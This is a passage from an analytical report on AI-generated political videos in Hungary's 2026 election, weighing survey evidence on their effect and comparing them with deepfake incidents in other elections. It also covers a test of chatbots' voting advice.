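Critics did point to specific cases. Brussels Signal reports that in February Meta removed war-related posts by three pro-government county news outlets, kisalfold.hu, bama.hu and szon.hu, for breaking its community rules. The Hungarian National Media Association protested that Meta was shaping what citizens could see before the election. That is a fair concern about any company with so many Hungarian users, but the Rapid Response System opened in mid-March, so it can't have caused the February removals.

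On 18 March the pro-government site Mandiner reported that Facebook was restricting Orbán's own posts. Its source was a post on X by the commentator Mario Nawfal, who claimed that a Tisza member who had once worked for Meta had urged supporters to report Orbán's content in large numbers. If so, ordinary users would have been reporting the posts through Facebook's standard form, without the involvement of fact-checkers or the Commission. Balázs Orbán later said that many users had told him they could not "like" Fidesz's posts. Euronews examined the claims in early April and found no substance in them.

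Meta's record before the system opened doesn't suggest hostility to Fidesz either. Lakmusz found that Meta had let through many prohibited ads from the party's candidates in January.

### Whose content the monitors reported

Most of the reports almost certainly concerned the pro-government side, although no breakdown by party seems to be public. The 15 ads sent to Google all promoted a government petition, and the 105 TikTok accounts had been active in the comments on Orbán's broadcasts. Political Capital found that pro-government actors remained the main source of political ads after the ban, and both it and Lakmusz focused their monitoring on ads. Even the two Facebook pages that posed as supporters of small opposition parties attacked Tisza.

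An unbiased monitor would have produced that imbalance too, because most accurate reports will be about whichever side places most of the prohibited ads, so the imbalance does not prove bias. Bias is also easiest to check for in ads, because anyone can look them up in Meta's Ad Library, and nobody has used it to show that the monitors overlooked a comparable number of Tisza ads.

Bias is harder to rule out with other content. Political Capital knew about Ellenszél's six realistic videos of invented Hungarians abroad, because it catalogued them. Dömötör's complaint would have merit if Political Capital reported unlabelled AI videos that helped Fidesz but not Ellenszél's, and much less if it reported both. The published totals don't show which videos it reported.

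TikTok's removals offer a limited comparison, since the company chose those targets itself. It removed more networks that helped Fidesz than networks that opposed the party, which suggests that the monitors' politics don't fully explain the imbalance.

Gergely Szilvay, a writer at Mandiner, told Brussels Signal that he wanted to know who was checking posts and "which posts are taken down and why". His request is reasonable, but the system's design makes it hard to meet. Its meetings are closed to the public, and participants don't share information about their work with the national coordinator. Participants publish periodic reports, but NMHH noted in May that those on the Hungarian election had not yet appeared. EDMO (2026) advises each of its hubs to publish a general account of its work after a vote.

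To settle a dispute about bias, outsiders would need a list of the reported items showing who published each one, which rule the monitors cited and what the platform did. A general account would not be enough. Political Capital and Lakmusz could publish most of this list without waiting for Meta, unless the system's rules forbid it.

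## What the videos did to voters

A week after the Rapid Response System opened, Political Capital commissioned a survey asking Hungarians about the AI videos they had already seen. The polling company Medián telephoned a random sample of 1,000 people aged 18 and over between 23 and 26 March 2026. According to Political Capital's Hungarian-language account, Medián weighted the sample by sex, age, education and type of settlement to match the census. Demény and colleagues report the answers.

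| What people said | Share | Who answered | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had made or altered | 73% | Everyone | ±2.8 points |
| They had at times been unsure whether a video was real | 52% | Those who had seen such videos | ±3.6 points |
| They had believed a video and later learned that it was AI | 37% | Unclear | ±3.0 or ±3.5 points |
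| They could recognise such videos themselves | 63% | Everyone | ±3.0 points |
| The average user could recognise them | 14% | Everyone | ±2.2 points |
| Using such videos in politics was entirely unacceptable | 90% | Everyone | ±1.9 points |

The margins come from the standard formula for a random sample, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people who answered. Before weighting, which widens them a little, the margins are at most 3.1 points for the whole sample and 3.6 points for the roughly 730 people who had seen such videos. The true figure for the 52% could be anywhere from 48% to 56%, so it may not be a majority.

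It is unclear whether the 37% is a share of all respondents or only of those who had noticed AI videos. Demény and colleagues call them "respondents" in the body of their report, which would mean about 370 people. In the summary, the figure comes right after the 52% "of those exposed", which would mean about 270 people, or 27% of all adults. The lower number seems more likely. If 370 people had believed a fake, and all of them were among the 730 who had noticed AI videos, they would make up half of that group, almost as many as had ever felt unsure, which is possible but seems high.

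Either way, the figure leaves out everyone who believed a video and never learned it was fake. It also doesn't show what the video was about, so someone who once believed a harmless clip may count the same as someone who thought Magyar had announced pension cuts.

(There is a smaller puzzle about the 73% and the 90%. A later Political Capital study describes them as shares of social media users, while the original report gives them as shares of all respondents.)

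### Seeing a video and noticing it

The 73% are people who said they had seen a political video they suspected was made with AI. They would include people who mistook an ordinary edited clip for AI, but not those who took the pension video for a real speech, unless another clip had looked artificial to them.

This makes it hard to interpret the largest difference in the survey. Among Tisza supporters, 88% said they had seen such videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. The 35-point gap is too large to be chance. Even with only 200 supporters of each party in the sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. Facebook may have shown Tisza supporters more of the videos, or both groups may have seen about as many and Tisza supporters recognised more of them as AI.

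People's confidence in their own judgement follows a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, Tisza supporters rated their ability to recognise AI videos above 4 on average, while Fidesz supporters rated theirs at 3.2. People aged 18 to 29 rated themselves at 4.3, and those aged 65 and over rated themselves below 3. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to say they had seen AI videos. These results fit the idea that recognition explains much of the gap, but younger people may simply spend more time on social media.

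If recognition explains much of it, the survey misses the voters who matter most, those the videos deceived completely. They would not have noticed any AI, so they would appear in neither the 73% nor the 52%.

Demény and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own ability to recognise AI videos. In the survey, 63% said they could recognise them, but only 14% thought the average user could. These answers conflict, because if 63% of people can do it, so can the average user. But the survey did not test anyone on an actual video, so people might instead be underestimating everyone else. Overconfidence is still the better guess, given how many admitted to having believed a fake.

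The uncertainty may also add to the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professor Nate Persily considers this a bigger worry than people believing fakes in Axios' article on American campaigns, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

### Nine in ten disliked it

Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, and his colleagues call the public's rejection of AI content "a key contributing factor" in its limited success. Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték, agrees that voters disliked it. Teczár (2026) interviewed her together with Krekó in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*. Urbán thinks Fidesz began using AI too early and "in too cheap a way". Her example is an image of Manfred Weber leading Magyar on a leash, which even an unsophisticated voter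 might suspect was fake. She adds that most commenters on such images objected to them, even on the Facebook pages of pro-government media.

The dislike was real, but it can't have decided many votes by itself, because most Fidesz voters disapproved of AI videos and voted for the party anyway. Fidesz won 38.6% of the vote. Even if all of the 10% of survey respondents who did not reject AI videos outright had voted for Fidesz, about three quarters of its voters would still have rejected them. This estimate is rough, because the survey covered adults in Hungary and the result includes votes from abroad.

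The timing doesn't support the argument either. Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI* (2025) reports that eight in ten of the 1,002 people polled by Publicus in November 2025 considered AI campaign videos election fraud. So the dislike was already widespread five months before the vote, and Tisza's lead was much the same in late March as in January. Anger at Fidesz was also strongest among people who already opposed it. In the Publicus poll, 78% of opposition supporters said Fidesz was using AI videos deceptively, compared with 26% of undecided voters.

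Disapproval does not make people immune, either. In the experiments with warning labels, deepfakes influenced even some people who knew they were fake.

Urbán also suggests that researchers paid too much attention to people who believed the propaganda and too little to those who saw through it. She thinks seeing the propaganda pushed many of the latter into politics, especially the young. The record turnout fits this, though people also had other reasons to vote in such an important election. If Urbán is right, the videos affected the election by helping Tisza.

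### The challenger and the economy

Another explanation is that Orbán finally had a serious opponent. Political Capital's *Miért vallhat kudarcot az államilag támogatott dezinformáció* (2026), a July study of why state-backed disinformation failed, cites a June 2025 Medián poll in which 53% considered Magyar suitable to be prime minister and 44% considered Orbán suitable. More people also expected Tisza to win (42%) than Fidesz (38%). That mattered because Fidesz had long benefited from seeming unbeatable.

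This explanation fits the timing better. Magyar was already ahead four months before the first video in Political Capital's catalogue came out, so those videos can't have created his advantage, either directly or through a backlash. But the poll doesn't show how many votes the advantage gained him, or whether he would have been further ahead in April without the videos.

The same is true of the economy. Urbán had begun to change her mind before the vote, after hearing an argument on a podcast that economic data predict election results and that propaganda makes little difference. She says the prediction turned out well. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026) also lists the poor economy, along with corruption scandals and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February. Because both countries were Orbán's allies, the war made it harder for him to present himself as the candidate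 of peace.

Krekó is warier of economic explanations because he has seen fear sway voters. He says that in 2022 more than half of voters believed, when they voted, that the opposition would send men to the front. That is a good reason not to assume that propaganda never matters, but it doesn't show that the belief won Fidesz the election. Many of these people may have accepted the claim because they already trusted Fidesz.

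### Fewer people feared the war

The most useful polls show whether people came to believe what Fidesz wanted them to. Fidesz's execution film and the anonymous war videos were meant to make Hungarians fear that the country would end up in the war. Polls by Policy Solutions, cited by Political Capital, found that the share of Hungarians who considered this a real danger fell from 46% in autumn 2025 to 29% by spring 2026.

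The share fell during the months when the most frightening videos came out. If the videos had worked on the public at large, it should have risen or at least held steady. This is the best evidence that they failed, though it is not conclusive. Fear might have fallen even further without them, and two polls can't show whether it fell before or after Fidesz released its film in February.

Medián's March survey for Political Capital also asked about two of the government's claims.

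| Group | Believed that Ukraine and the West wanted to drag Hungary into the war | Believed that Brussels was forcing Hungary to raise taxes and cut benefits to pay for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 26% | 31% |
| Fidesz voters | 78% | 79% |
| Undecided voters | 23% | – |
| Tisza voters | 4% | – |

Twenty-six per cent of the electorate is about two million people, so the war message did not fail with everyone. Political Capital concludes that the AI campaign mainly strengthened the views of Fidesz's core voters and won over hardly anyone new. The figures are consistent with that, but also with the videos having had no effect, because Fidesz voters heard the same claims from Orbán, public television and the billboards. To show that the videos strengthened anyone's views, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they watched them.

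Krekó suggests fatigue as one reason the fear faded. He says Fidesz had always been able to offer protection from something new in earlier campaigns, but this time it had only the war, which was four years old. Urbán thinks fear of the war was already wearing off by 2024.

An incident in Serbia suggests that voters' distrust extended beyond the war videos. About a week before the vote, the Serbian authorities reported explosives near a pipeline that carries Russian gas to Hungary, and the Hungarian government treated this as a serious threat. In a Medián poll on 7 and 8 April, 61% of respondents thought it was a deception, as did 57% of those without a party. Even among Fidesz voters, only 59% accepted the government's account. The government made this claim without AI video, so a dislike of AI can't explain why so many people rejected it. A general loss of trust in the government explains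 it better.

Fidesz may not have noticed that loss of trust. Political Capital argues that pro-government pollsters kept telling the party it would win, which gave its leaders little reason to change the campaign.

### Independent media, warnings and the ad ban

Several researchers also credit the people who worked against disinformation. Krekó and colleagues mention the independent media, whose investigations challenged the government's account. Urbán praises experts, especially András Rácz, who described possible Russian operations in advance. EDMO says fact-checkers and researchers played "an important role" in the defeat.

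Some polling supports the point about Russia. Krekó says a majority of voters in the March survey saw Russian interference as the main outside threat to the election, ahead of interference by Brussels. Journalists and experts had clearly reached many people, although Magyar had also campaigned on the subject. The leaked calls between Szijjártó and Lavrov came out only after the survey. None of this measures an effect on votes, and some of the people who credit the journalists and experts took part in that work themselves.

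Urbán and Krekó differ slightly over the platforms' ban on political ads. Urbán says its importance is "hard to overestimate". Krekó also considers it important but points out that Fidesz was disappointed with its result in 2024, even though it spent more on online ads than anyone else in Europe. He isn't certain that more ads would have worked in 2026.

Magyar did better than Orbán without ads. His fifty most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's top fifty, according to Political Capital. But a politician who is already popular gets more likes, so this doesn't show whether the posts won Magyar any support.

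### Why the result cannot settle it

Among votes cast in Hungary, Tisza beat Fidesz by 55.8% to 36.3%, a gap of 19.5 points. If the videos persuaded 2% of voters to choose Fidesz instead of Tisza, the gap without them would have been 23.5 points. If the videos annoyed people and moved 2% of voters the other way, the gap without them would have been 15.5 points, and Tisza would still have won.

The polls varied too much to distinguish these cases. In the final weeks they put Tisza's lead at anywhere from nine to 23 points, so a four-point effect in either direction would not be detectable. But two per cent of voters is about 130,000 people, which could decide a close election.

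It might even have mattered in this election. Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. With a somewhat more effective campaign, Fidesz could have lost the election and still stopped Tisza from changing the constitution on its own.

The explanations are also hard to separate because they depend on one another. A trusted challenger makes people more willing to doubt the government, and a weak economy makes them more willing to listen to a challenger. All of them were present at once in a single election. A list of plausible causes can't show how much each contributed, or whether Fidesz would have won if one had been missing.

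To isolate the videos' effect, researchers could show the execution film to a random half of a group of Hungarians, show the other half something unrelated, and ask both halves about the war and Magyar a few weeks later. They could also compare the vote in Pest County No. 5, which the anonymous war ads targeted, with the vote in similar constituencies nearby. That would be less reliable, because the ads also reached people outside the constituency and the Fidesz candidate there was a minister. Neither method would measure the effect of the whole campaign, but both would reveal more than the national result does.

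### Chatbots that overlooked Tisza

Some voters may also have asked AI for advice. In a July article for a Norwegian news site, *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, Marton (2026) reported that when ChatGPT was given a fictional voter with exactly Tisza's positions, it identified the party in at most one of ten attempts.

Liberties ran the test and published its first results in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), five days before the vote. The researchers took the positions of the five parties with national lists from a draft of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian site that matches voters to parties. They turned each party's positions into the views of an imaginary voter and gave them to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, asking either whom to vote for or how closely the views matched each party. They made each request ten times, for 200 answers in all.

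They used the free versions, ChatGPT on 23 March and Gemini on 24 March, with Hungarian settings and a fresh session each time. The preliminary report does not name the models behind them, so nobody can tell from it whether a paid or newer version would have done better. It gives these results for the two main parties when the imaginary voter asked for advice:

| Chatbot | Voter's views | Put the right party first | Mentioned Tisza at all |
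|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Tisza's | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ChatGPT | Fidesz's | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini | Tisza's | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini | Fidesz's | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

ChatGPT therefore scored zero in the preliminary report, and the one-in-ten figure is Gemini's. Marton may have confused the two chatbots, or Liberties may have counted differently in its full study. *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026), Liberties' summary from the week of the vote, also says that ChatGPT never put Tisza first.

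The difference is a single answer, and ten answers is a small sample. Even a chatbot that picked Tisza a quarter of the time would leave it out of all ten answers in about one test in 18. But when the researchers asked for percentages instead, ChatGPT scored many parties, including some that were not running, but never Tisza. Its scores were also inconsistent. For the same Fidesz-aligned views, it put the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another.

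Rónay (2026), in *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, argues that the chatbots had an outdated picture of Hungarian politics and did not favour Orbán as such. They had learned from fifteen years of writing about Fidesz and much less about Tisza, which had risen quickly. This is probably right, since ChatGPT also kept bringing up Momentum, an older opposition party that wasn't running. Arning also sees no sign of deliberate bias, though the cause would have made no difference to users who followed the advice.

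Real users would rarely paste in a party's full list of positions, so they may have received better or worse answers than the imaginary voters. Arning says it isn't known how many people ask chatbots for political advice. Simon writes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Liberties does not claim the errors affected the result. In half its answers to the imaginary Tisza voter, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. That party fell far short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament, so few real Tisza supporters can have taken such advice.

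## Comparison with elections in the United States, Poland, Georgia and elsewhere

Nobody can rerun the Hungarian campaign without the videos, but other countries have held elections in which people used AI differently. The best-known cases are very different from Hungary's. In several, a single fake appeared in the last three days before a vote, and whoever made it tried to stay hidden.

### Fakes in the last three days

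In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Tech Policy Press estimates that up to 20,000 people received the call, and the Munich Security Conference (2024) up to 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a street magician to make the recording. Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024), an assessment for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the magician said it took twenty minutes and cost a dollar.

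The US communications regulator banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days, and later fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, half of them for voter suppression, after he testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In a civil case, however, a federal court found that he had violated the Voting Rights Act and barred him from sending deceptive AI robocalls. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, says the ruling sets a precedent, but it is probably a weak one because Kramer never appeared and the court ruled by default. A magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) had also advised against the permanent injunction the plaintiffs proposed, and recommended a different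 one.

Nobody has shown that the call kept people at home. Fortune (2024) reports that Kramer denied it had, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But Biden could have won easily and still lost some votes because of the call, so his margin doesn't show whether it had an effect. Fidesz's defeat likewise doesn't show whether AI-driven influence affected the vote in Hungary.

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is a more serious test because it was close. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying Roma votes with the journalist Monika Tódová. Slovakia's 48-hour campaign silence made it hard for parties and the media to reply. Users shared the recording thousands of times on Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won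 the election.

Demény and colleagues argue that the effect was "visible in the results". In the last week, the pollster Focus had Smer ahead by 1.5 points and Median by 0.5. Smer won by 4.9 points, 22.9% to 18%.

This comparison is not enough to support the conclusion. If each pollster questioned about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the lead was about 3.9 points. The result is therefore within the margin of the Focus poll and just outside that of the Median poll. Both polls also came out before the recording, so voters could have moved towards Smer before anyone had heard it. Exit polls on election day also undercounted Smer voters, putting Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. The recording cannot explain that error, because the respondents had already voted, so the earlier polls had probably undercounted Smer voters too.

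The Munich Security Conference calls the result an "upset loss" for Progressive Slovakia, although both final polls already had the party behind. It considers the recording's role uncertain. After the Hungarian election, Krekó and colleagues, who are the same five researchers as Demény and colleagues, wrote only that audio deepfakes "might have had an impact". The evidence supports that and nothing stronger. (Slovak police were preparing to investigate the recording for a third time more than a year after the vote, and the published accounts name no culprit.)

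The evidence from Ireland is weaker still. Three days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Demény and colleagues write that her support peaked at 44% on 21 October and had dropped to 40% by 23 October, after the video. But the two figures come from separate poll reports. RTÉ's headline on the first was that Connolly had increased her lead, and the Irish Examiner's on the second was that she "extends commanding lead". A candidate's share can fall while her lead grows, for example if one poll counts more people as undecided.

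Even if one company had run both polls in the same way, a four-point difference between two samples of 1,000 would be within the margin of error. Some people in the second poll may have answered before the video reached them. Meta had removed the video by 22 October, and Connolly won 63.36% of first-preference votes. Demény and colleagues report that the video confused people, but there is no good evidence that it reduced her support.

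Defending against fakes like these depends mostly on speed, because removing a false withdrawal announcement a week after it appears is practically useless. Speed mattered less in Hungary, where Lakmusz exposed the doctored conscription quotation six months before the vote but Fidesz's side kept using it.

### Images, parodies and a cloned Harris

Donald Trump's supporters came closer to the Hungarian style in the 2024 presidential campaign. In August Trump reposted the "Swifties for Trump" images, some of them AI-generated, which presented the singer Taylor Swift as his supporter. Swift publicly corrected the claim. Elon Musk posted an AI image of Kamala Harris as a communist dictator. A video used a clone of Harris's voice to make her appear to call herself a "deep state puppet". Its creator included the word "parody" in the YouTube title, but copies of a video do not necessarily keep its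 title, just as NEM's copy of the telephone video did not keep Orbán's AI notice.

Most later assessments found that AI did not decide the 2024 US election. The false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets began with politicians, and the AI images came afterwards. Many of the misleading videos that PolitiFact examined were real footage edited without AI. Even Storm-1516, the Russian group behind several false stories about Tisza, relied on a staged video of a woman claiming that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covers elections around the world, similarly concludes that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

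The experts disagree about why AI mattered so little, though their explanations could both be right. Daniel Schiff, a researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that bans, detection and public warnings had all helped. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College thinks traditional formats were still more effective. The Munich Security Conference also saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election, but its analysis stops in September 2024, before the US presidential election.

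Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated in 2024. That figure depends on what fact-checkers choose to rate. Lakmusz chose not to check the execution film or the telephone video, so a similar count for Hungary would leave out much of what made the campaign unusual.

Canada has better figures, because researchers measured the images directly. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote, and it flagged 5.9% of them. In a test, the detector had missed about 22% of fakes and wrongly flagged just under 1% of real images, so the true share was probably nearer 6.6%. The researchers call all the flagged images deepfakes, but many were memes, artwork or altered logos.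 Politically harmful fakes accounted for only 0.1% of views on X. Realistic but invented news pictures were rare, though they drew more views than most other political fakes.

The Canadians who posted the most fakes generally had small followings. In Hungary, the publishers included the prime minister, his party and a campaign group with money for ads, so Canada's low figure doesn't show what happens when a government uses the same tools. Livernoche and colleagues also did not study video or Facebook, which together make up all of Political Capital's catalogue.

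American candidates have used more AI since 2024. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked for AI-generated text and images in the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. The detectable amount rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. The paper also cites an estimate that campaigns and their backers had spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 election cycle. Incumbents' campaigns used significantly less AI content than challengers', the reverse of what happened in Hungary.

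Twenty-six American states passed laws on deceptive AI election content between 2019 and 2025. Gueorguieva and colleagues found little sign that these laws changed how much candidates used AI, apart from a modest difference in federal races. This is a limited test of the laws, because the study counted all AI content and most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. The American Prospect (2026) reports that most of the laws require disclosure and do not restrict the use of AI itself.

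Most of the American laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote. In Hungary, a 120-day rule would have started on 13 December 2025, after eight of the videos in the Hungarian catalogue had come out, including the fox cartoon and the deepfake about pensions.

### A cloned voice in Poland

Poland's clearest case of manipulated audio comes from the 2023 parliamentary campaign. Civic Platform, then the main opposition party, released an advertisement that combined real footage of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, with an AI clone of his voice reading leaked emails attributed to him. The party acknowledged the AI voice only after people criticised the ad.

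The Polish ad resembles the video in which Balázs Orbán had an AI-generated Magyar announce pension cuts, since in both cases a party made its opponent appear to say something he had never said aloud. If the emails were authentic, the Polish ad invented only the speech and not the opinions in it, whereas the Hungarian video also attributed other people's words to Magyar. A rule that required only a label would treat the two the same way.

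In her account of Poland's presidential election of May 2025, Quaritsch describes attempts to impersonate candidates, a foreign campaign that apparently bought Facebook ads, and TikTok videos that alleged election fraud and had millions of views. She doesn't mention a cloned voice. No study seems to have measured how either the 2023 ad or the 2025 videos affected voters.

### Georgia's governing party

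Georgia is a closer political comparison. Before the parliamentary election of 26 October 2024, EDMO described the government and its party, Georgian Dream, as the country's main source of disinformation. In earlier years they had left anti-Western propaganda to others.

*Georgia's ruling party using Facebook ads to claim Western interference* (Buziashvili and Gelava, 2024) identifies 257 ads alleging Western meddling, coups or foreign agents on five Facebook pages belonging to the ruling party, the prime minister and allied media. The count is too low because the researchers could search text but had no good way to transcribe videos in Georgian. Most of the ads they found cost less than $99. The paper does not describe any of them as AI-generated. Two days before the vote, finance ministry officials raided both researchers' homes.

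Much of the fabricated news in Georgia required no AI either. EDMO reported that a pro-Kremlin television channel falsely claimed the EU's ambassador was campaigning for an opposition party. Its other examples include a politician's remarks recycled from a 2020 broadcast and altered slogans on Georgian Dream's banners, so both sides were targets. Myth Detector's *Newly-Created Facebook Pages Targeting Political Parties Ahead of Parliamentary Elections* (2024) describes four pages, all less than six months old, that posted manipulated images and videos about political parties.

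AI-generated content also appeared before Georgia's 2024 election, mostly from anonymous sources. OC Media's *Deep fakes ‘target’ Georgian opposition on TikTok ahead of elections* (2024) reports that the Georgian election monitor ISFED found social media videos with forged voices of President Salome Zourabichvili and Giorgi Gakharia, the leader of an opposition party. Nobody has publicly tied the forgeries to Georgian Dream.

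Another recording shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was involved at all. Three days after the vote, a Telegram channel published a phone call in which a man claiming to be the activist Giorgi Taktakishvili warned ODIHR's spokesperson not to take a bribe from Georgian Dream. The spokesperson confirmed that she had received such a call, but Taktakishvili denied making it. Myth Detector's *What do we know about the “terrorist” phone call* reports that when specialists tested the recording, one program gave probabilities of manipulation from 13% to 99%, depending on the method, and another found no AI. The voice was deeper than Taktakishvili's and had a Russian accent. The caller may have cloned his voice or simply given a false name.

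On 16 October, Georgia's State Security Service warned that political groups were preparing deepfakes of officials and would present them as leaks from the service. The prime minister blamed the "radical opposition and their foreign patrons". The warning may have been sincere, but it also gave the government a way, in advance, to dismiss any genuine leak in the last ten days of the campaign as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The warning went further than anything Szijjártó said about his recorded calls with Lavrov.

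Georgian Dream relied mainly on conventional propaganda and kept power, and the Constitutional Court rejected the president's and the opposition's challenges to the result. Fidesz added large amounts of AI to its conventional propaganda and lost. The two elections differed in too many other ways to show that AI hurt Fidesz, but they make it harder to argue that a government needs AI to win.

### Romania, Germany and the growth of EU enforcement

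The main concern in Romania's presidential election of November 2024 was hidden coordination. Quaritsch reports that the intelligence services uncovered a campaign involving more than 25,000 TikTok accounts. Some influencers promoted a candidate without disclosing that they were paid to do so, and political content was labelled as entertainment. Romania annulled the election, a far more drastic remedy than any the Hungarian authorities considered.

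The European Commission used the DSA quickly on that occasion. It ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks from 24 November, and on 17 December it opened a formal case. The order ran until the end of March 2025, so it also covered Germany's election on 23 February. Alvarado Rincón's *The DSA Alone Won’t Save Democracy* describes a further step in January, when Musk was promoting the far-right AfD on X. The Commission extended its existing case against the platform, demanded internal documents about its recommendation system, and ordered the company to keep records of future changes to that system.

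The Commission could therefore act publicly during a campaign, before reaching a final decision. It took no publicly known action of this kind over Facebook before the Hungarian vote, although it had an open case against Meta. Alvarado Rincón advises researchers to add evidence to existing cases, because persuading the Commission to open a new one is harder, but warns that even doing so is unlikely to resolve a problem before an election.

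Germany also ran a stress test before its election, which Hungary apparently did not. On 24 January 2025, Germany's coordinator, the Federal Network Agency, held a roundtable with seven large technology companies, the authorities and civil society groups. A week later, the agency and the Commission tested the same companies on invented incidents, including deepfakes, coordinated fake accounts, and harassment meant to silence people. Germany had little time to prepare for its snap election, while Hungary's coordinator had known for years roughly when its election would be. Hungary's coordinator also held a roundtable, but no civil society groups were listed among the participants.

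Platforms can do well in a rehearsal and still miss problems during a real election. A press report cited by Alvarado Rincón said that the platforms had passed the German rehearsal, but Quaritsch lists missing election labels on relevant profiles, false claims and hate speech in Facebook ads, and suspected bias in X's algorithm during the same campaign.

The Rapid Response System developed more slowly. In February 2025 the Commission said it should open well in advance, cover every relevant language and give detailed feedback on reports. In Hungary it opened four weeks before the vote, and Google never answered Political Capital in writing. Platforms had cut their commitments under the disinformation code by 31% before the code became part of the DSA framework. Commitments to support fact-checkers, many of whom file these reports unpaid, fell the most, by 64%.

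### Had no EU country seen this before?

Demény and colleagues described Hungary as unprecedented, writing that no EU country had seen "such a massive proliferation of deepfakes generated by governmental actors". Krekó and colleagues later wrote that Fidesz had exploited AI-driven disinformation to a degree no other EU country had experienced. This claim is broader because it also compares Fidesz with opposition parties and foreign operations.

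Parties had openly used AI in earlier campaigns. French far-right campaigners published AI images of migrants arriving by sea in 2024, and the AfD filled its German campaign with AI images of idealised blond families and menacing immigrants. One video shared by its co-leader, Alice Weidel, had more than 730,000 views. Demény and colleagues call the video a deepfake, though by their description it contrasts types of people and doesn't impersonate anyone. Russian-backed accounts also spread AI images and videos of Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor.

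The AfD was in opposition, however, and so was Civic Platform when it cloned Morawiecki's voice. None of these EU cases involves a governing party that published AI attacks on its opponent for months while its allies paid to promote them. The known scale also differs. Fidesz and NEM's catalogued videos had about 90 million plays in a country with 8.1 million voters. Germany has roughly seven times as many voters, but the comparison with Weidel's video is imperfect because it is only one of many and X and Facebook count views differently.

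The narrower claim is therefore probably right about AI-generated videos but less convincing about deepfakes. In Hungary, cartoons and obvious fiction got most of the views. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the term "deep roasts" for AI content that openly mocks a politician, which describes the straitjacket video better than "deepfake" does. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues more generally that a preoccupation with deception has obscured many political uses of generative AI.

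Both versions still have two weaknesses. One is that Political Capital catalogued Hungarian videos in detail, but nobody has published a comparable catalogue for every other EU country, and a smaller country's videos could easily escape notice abroad. The other is that Hungary may be the first case partly because of when it voted. In 2024 AI content was still less convincing, and practised forgers often had little reason to switch to it, while in 2022 a government could not have campaigned as Fidesz did in 2026.

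The Sun (Malaysia) (2025) said Orbán's AI posts followed the example of Trump, who had repeatedly published fabricated videos as president.

Fidesz's openness also made some of Europe's preparations irrelevant. Investigators spent months trying to identify who had made the Slovak recording, but anyone could see whose page had published the execution film. Removing a network of fake accounts doesn't affect posts from a prime minister's own account.

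The table compares the cases. "None measured" means that no reliable measurement is public, not that research found no effect.

| Election | Publisher | Form | Timing | Known reach | Response | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia 2023 | Unknown | Fake audio | 2 days before | Thousands of shares | Police investigations | Smer beat its polls, cause unclear |
| Poland 2023 | Opposition party | Cloned voice in an ad | About 7 weeks before | Unknown | Criticism, then disclosure | None measured |
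| US primary 2024 | Consultant, covertly | Cloned voice by phone | 2 days before | Up to 20,000–25,000 people | Fines, acquittal, civil injunction | None measured |
| US presidential 2024 | Trump, Musk and supporters | AI images, cloned voice | July–September | Unknown | Public correction by Swift | None measured |
| Georgia 2024 | Governing party; anonymous accounts | Ads with no known AI; forged voices | June–October | 257 ads found | Monitoring and fact-checks | None measured |
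| Romania 2024 | Covert network, paid influencers | Coordinated TikTok activity | Before the first round | Over 25,000 accounts | Annulment, EU case against TikTok | Disputed |
| Germany 2025 | AfD; Russian-backed accounts | AI images and videos | During the campaign | 730,000 views for one video | Rehearsal, wider EU case against X | Result matched the polls |
| Ireland 2025 | Unknown | Deepfake video | 3 days before | Wide, no count | Removal by Meta | No clear fall in support |
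| Hungary 2026 | Governing party and allies | AI videos, mostly open fiction | October–April | About 90 million plays | Fact-checks, removal of many ads | Fear of war fell; effect on votes unknown |
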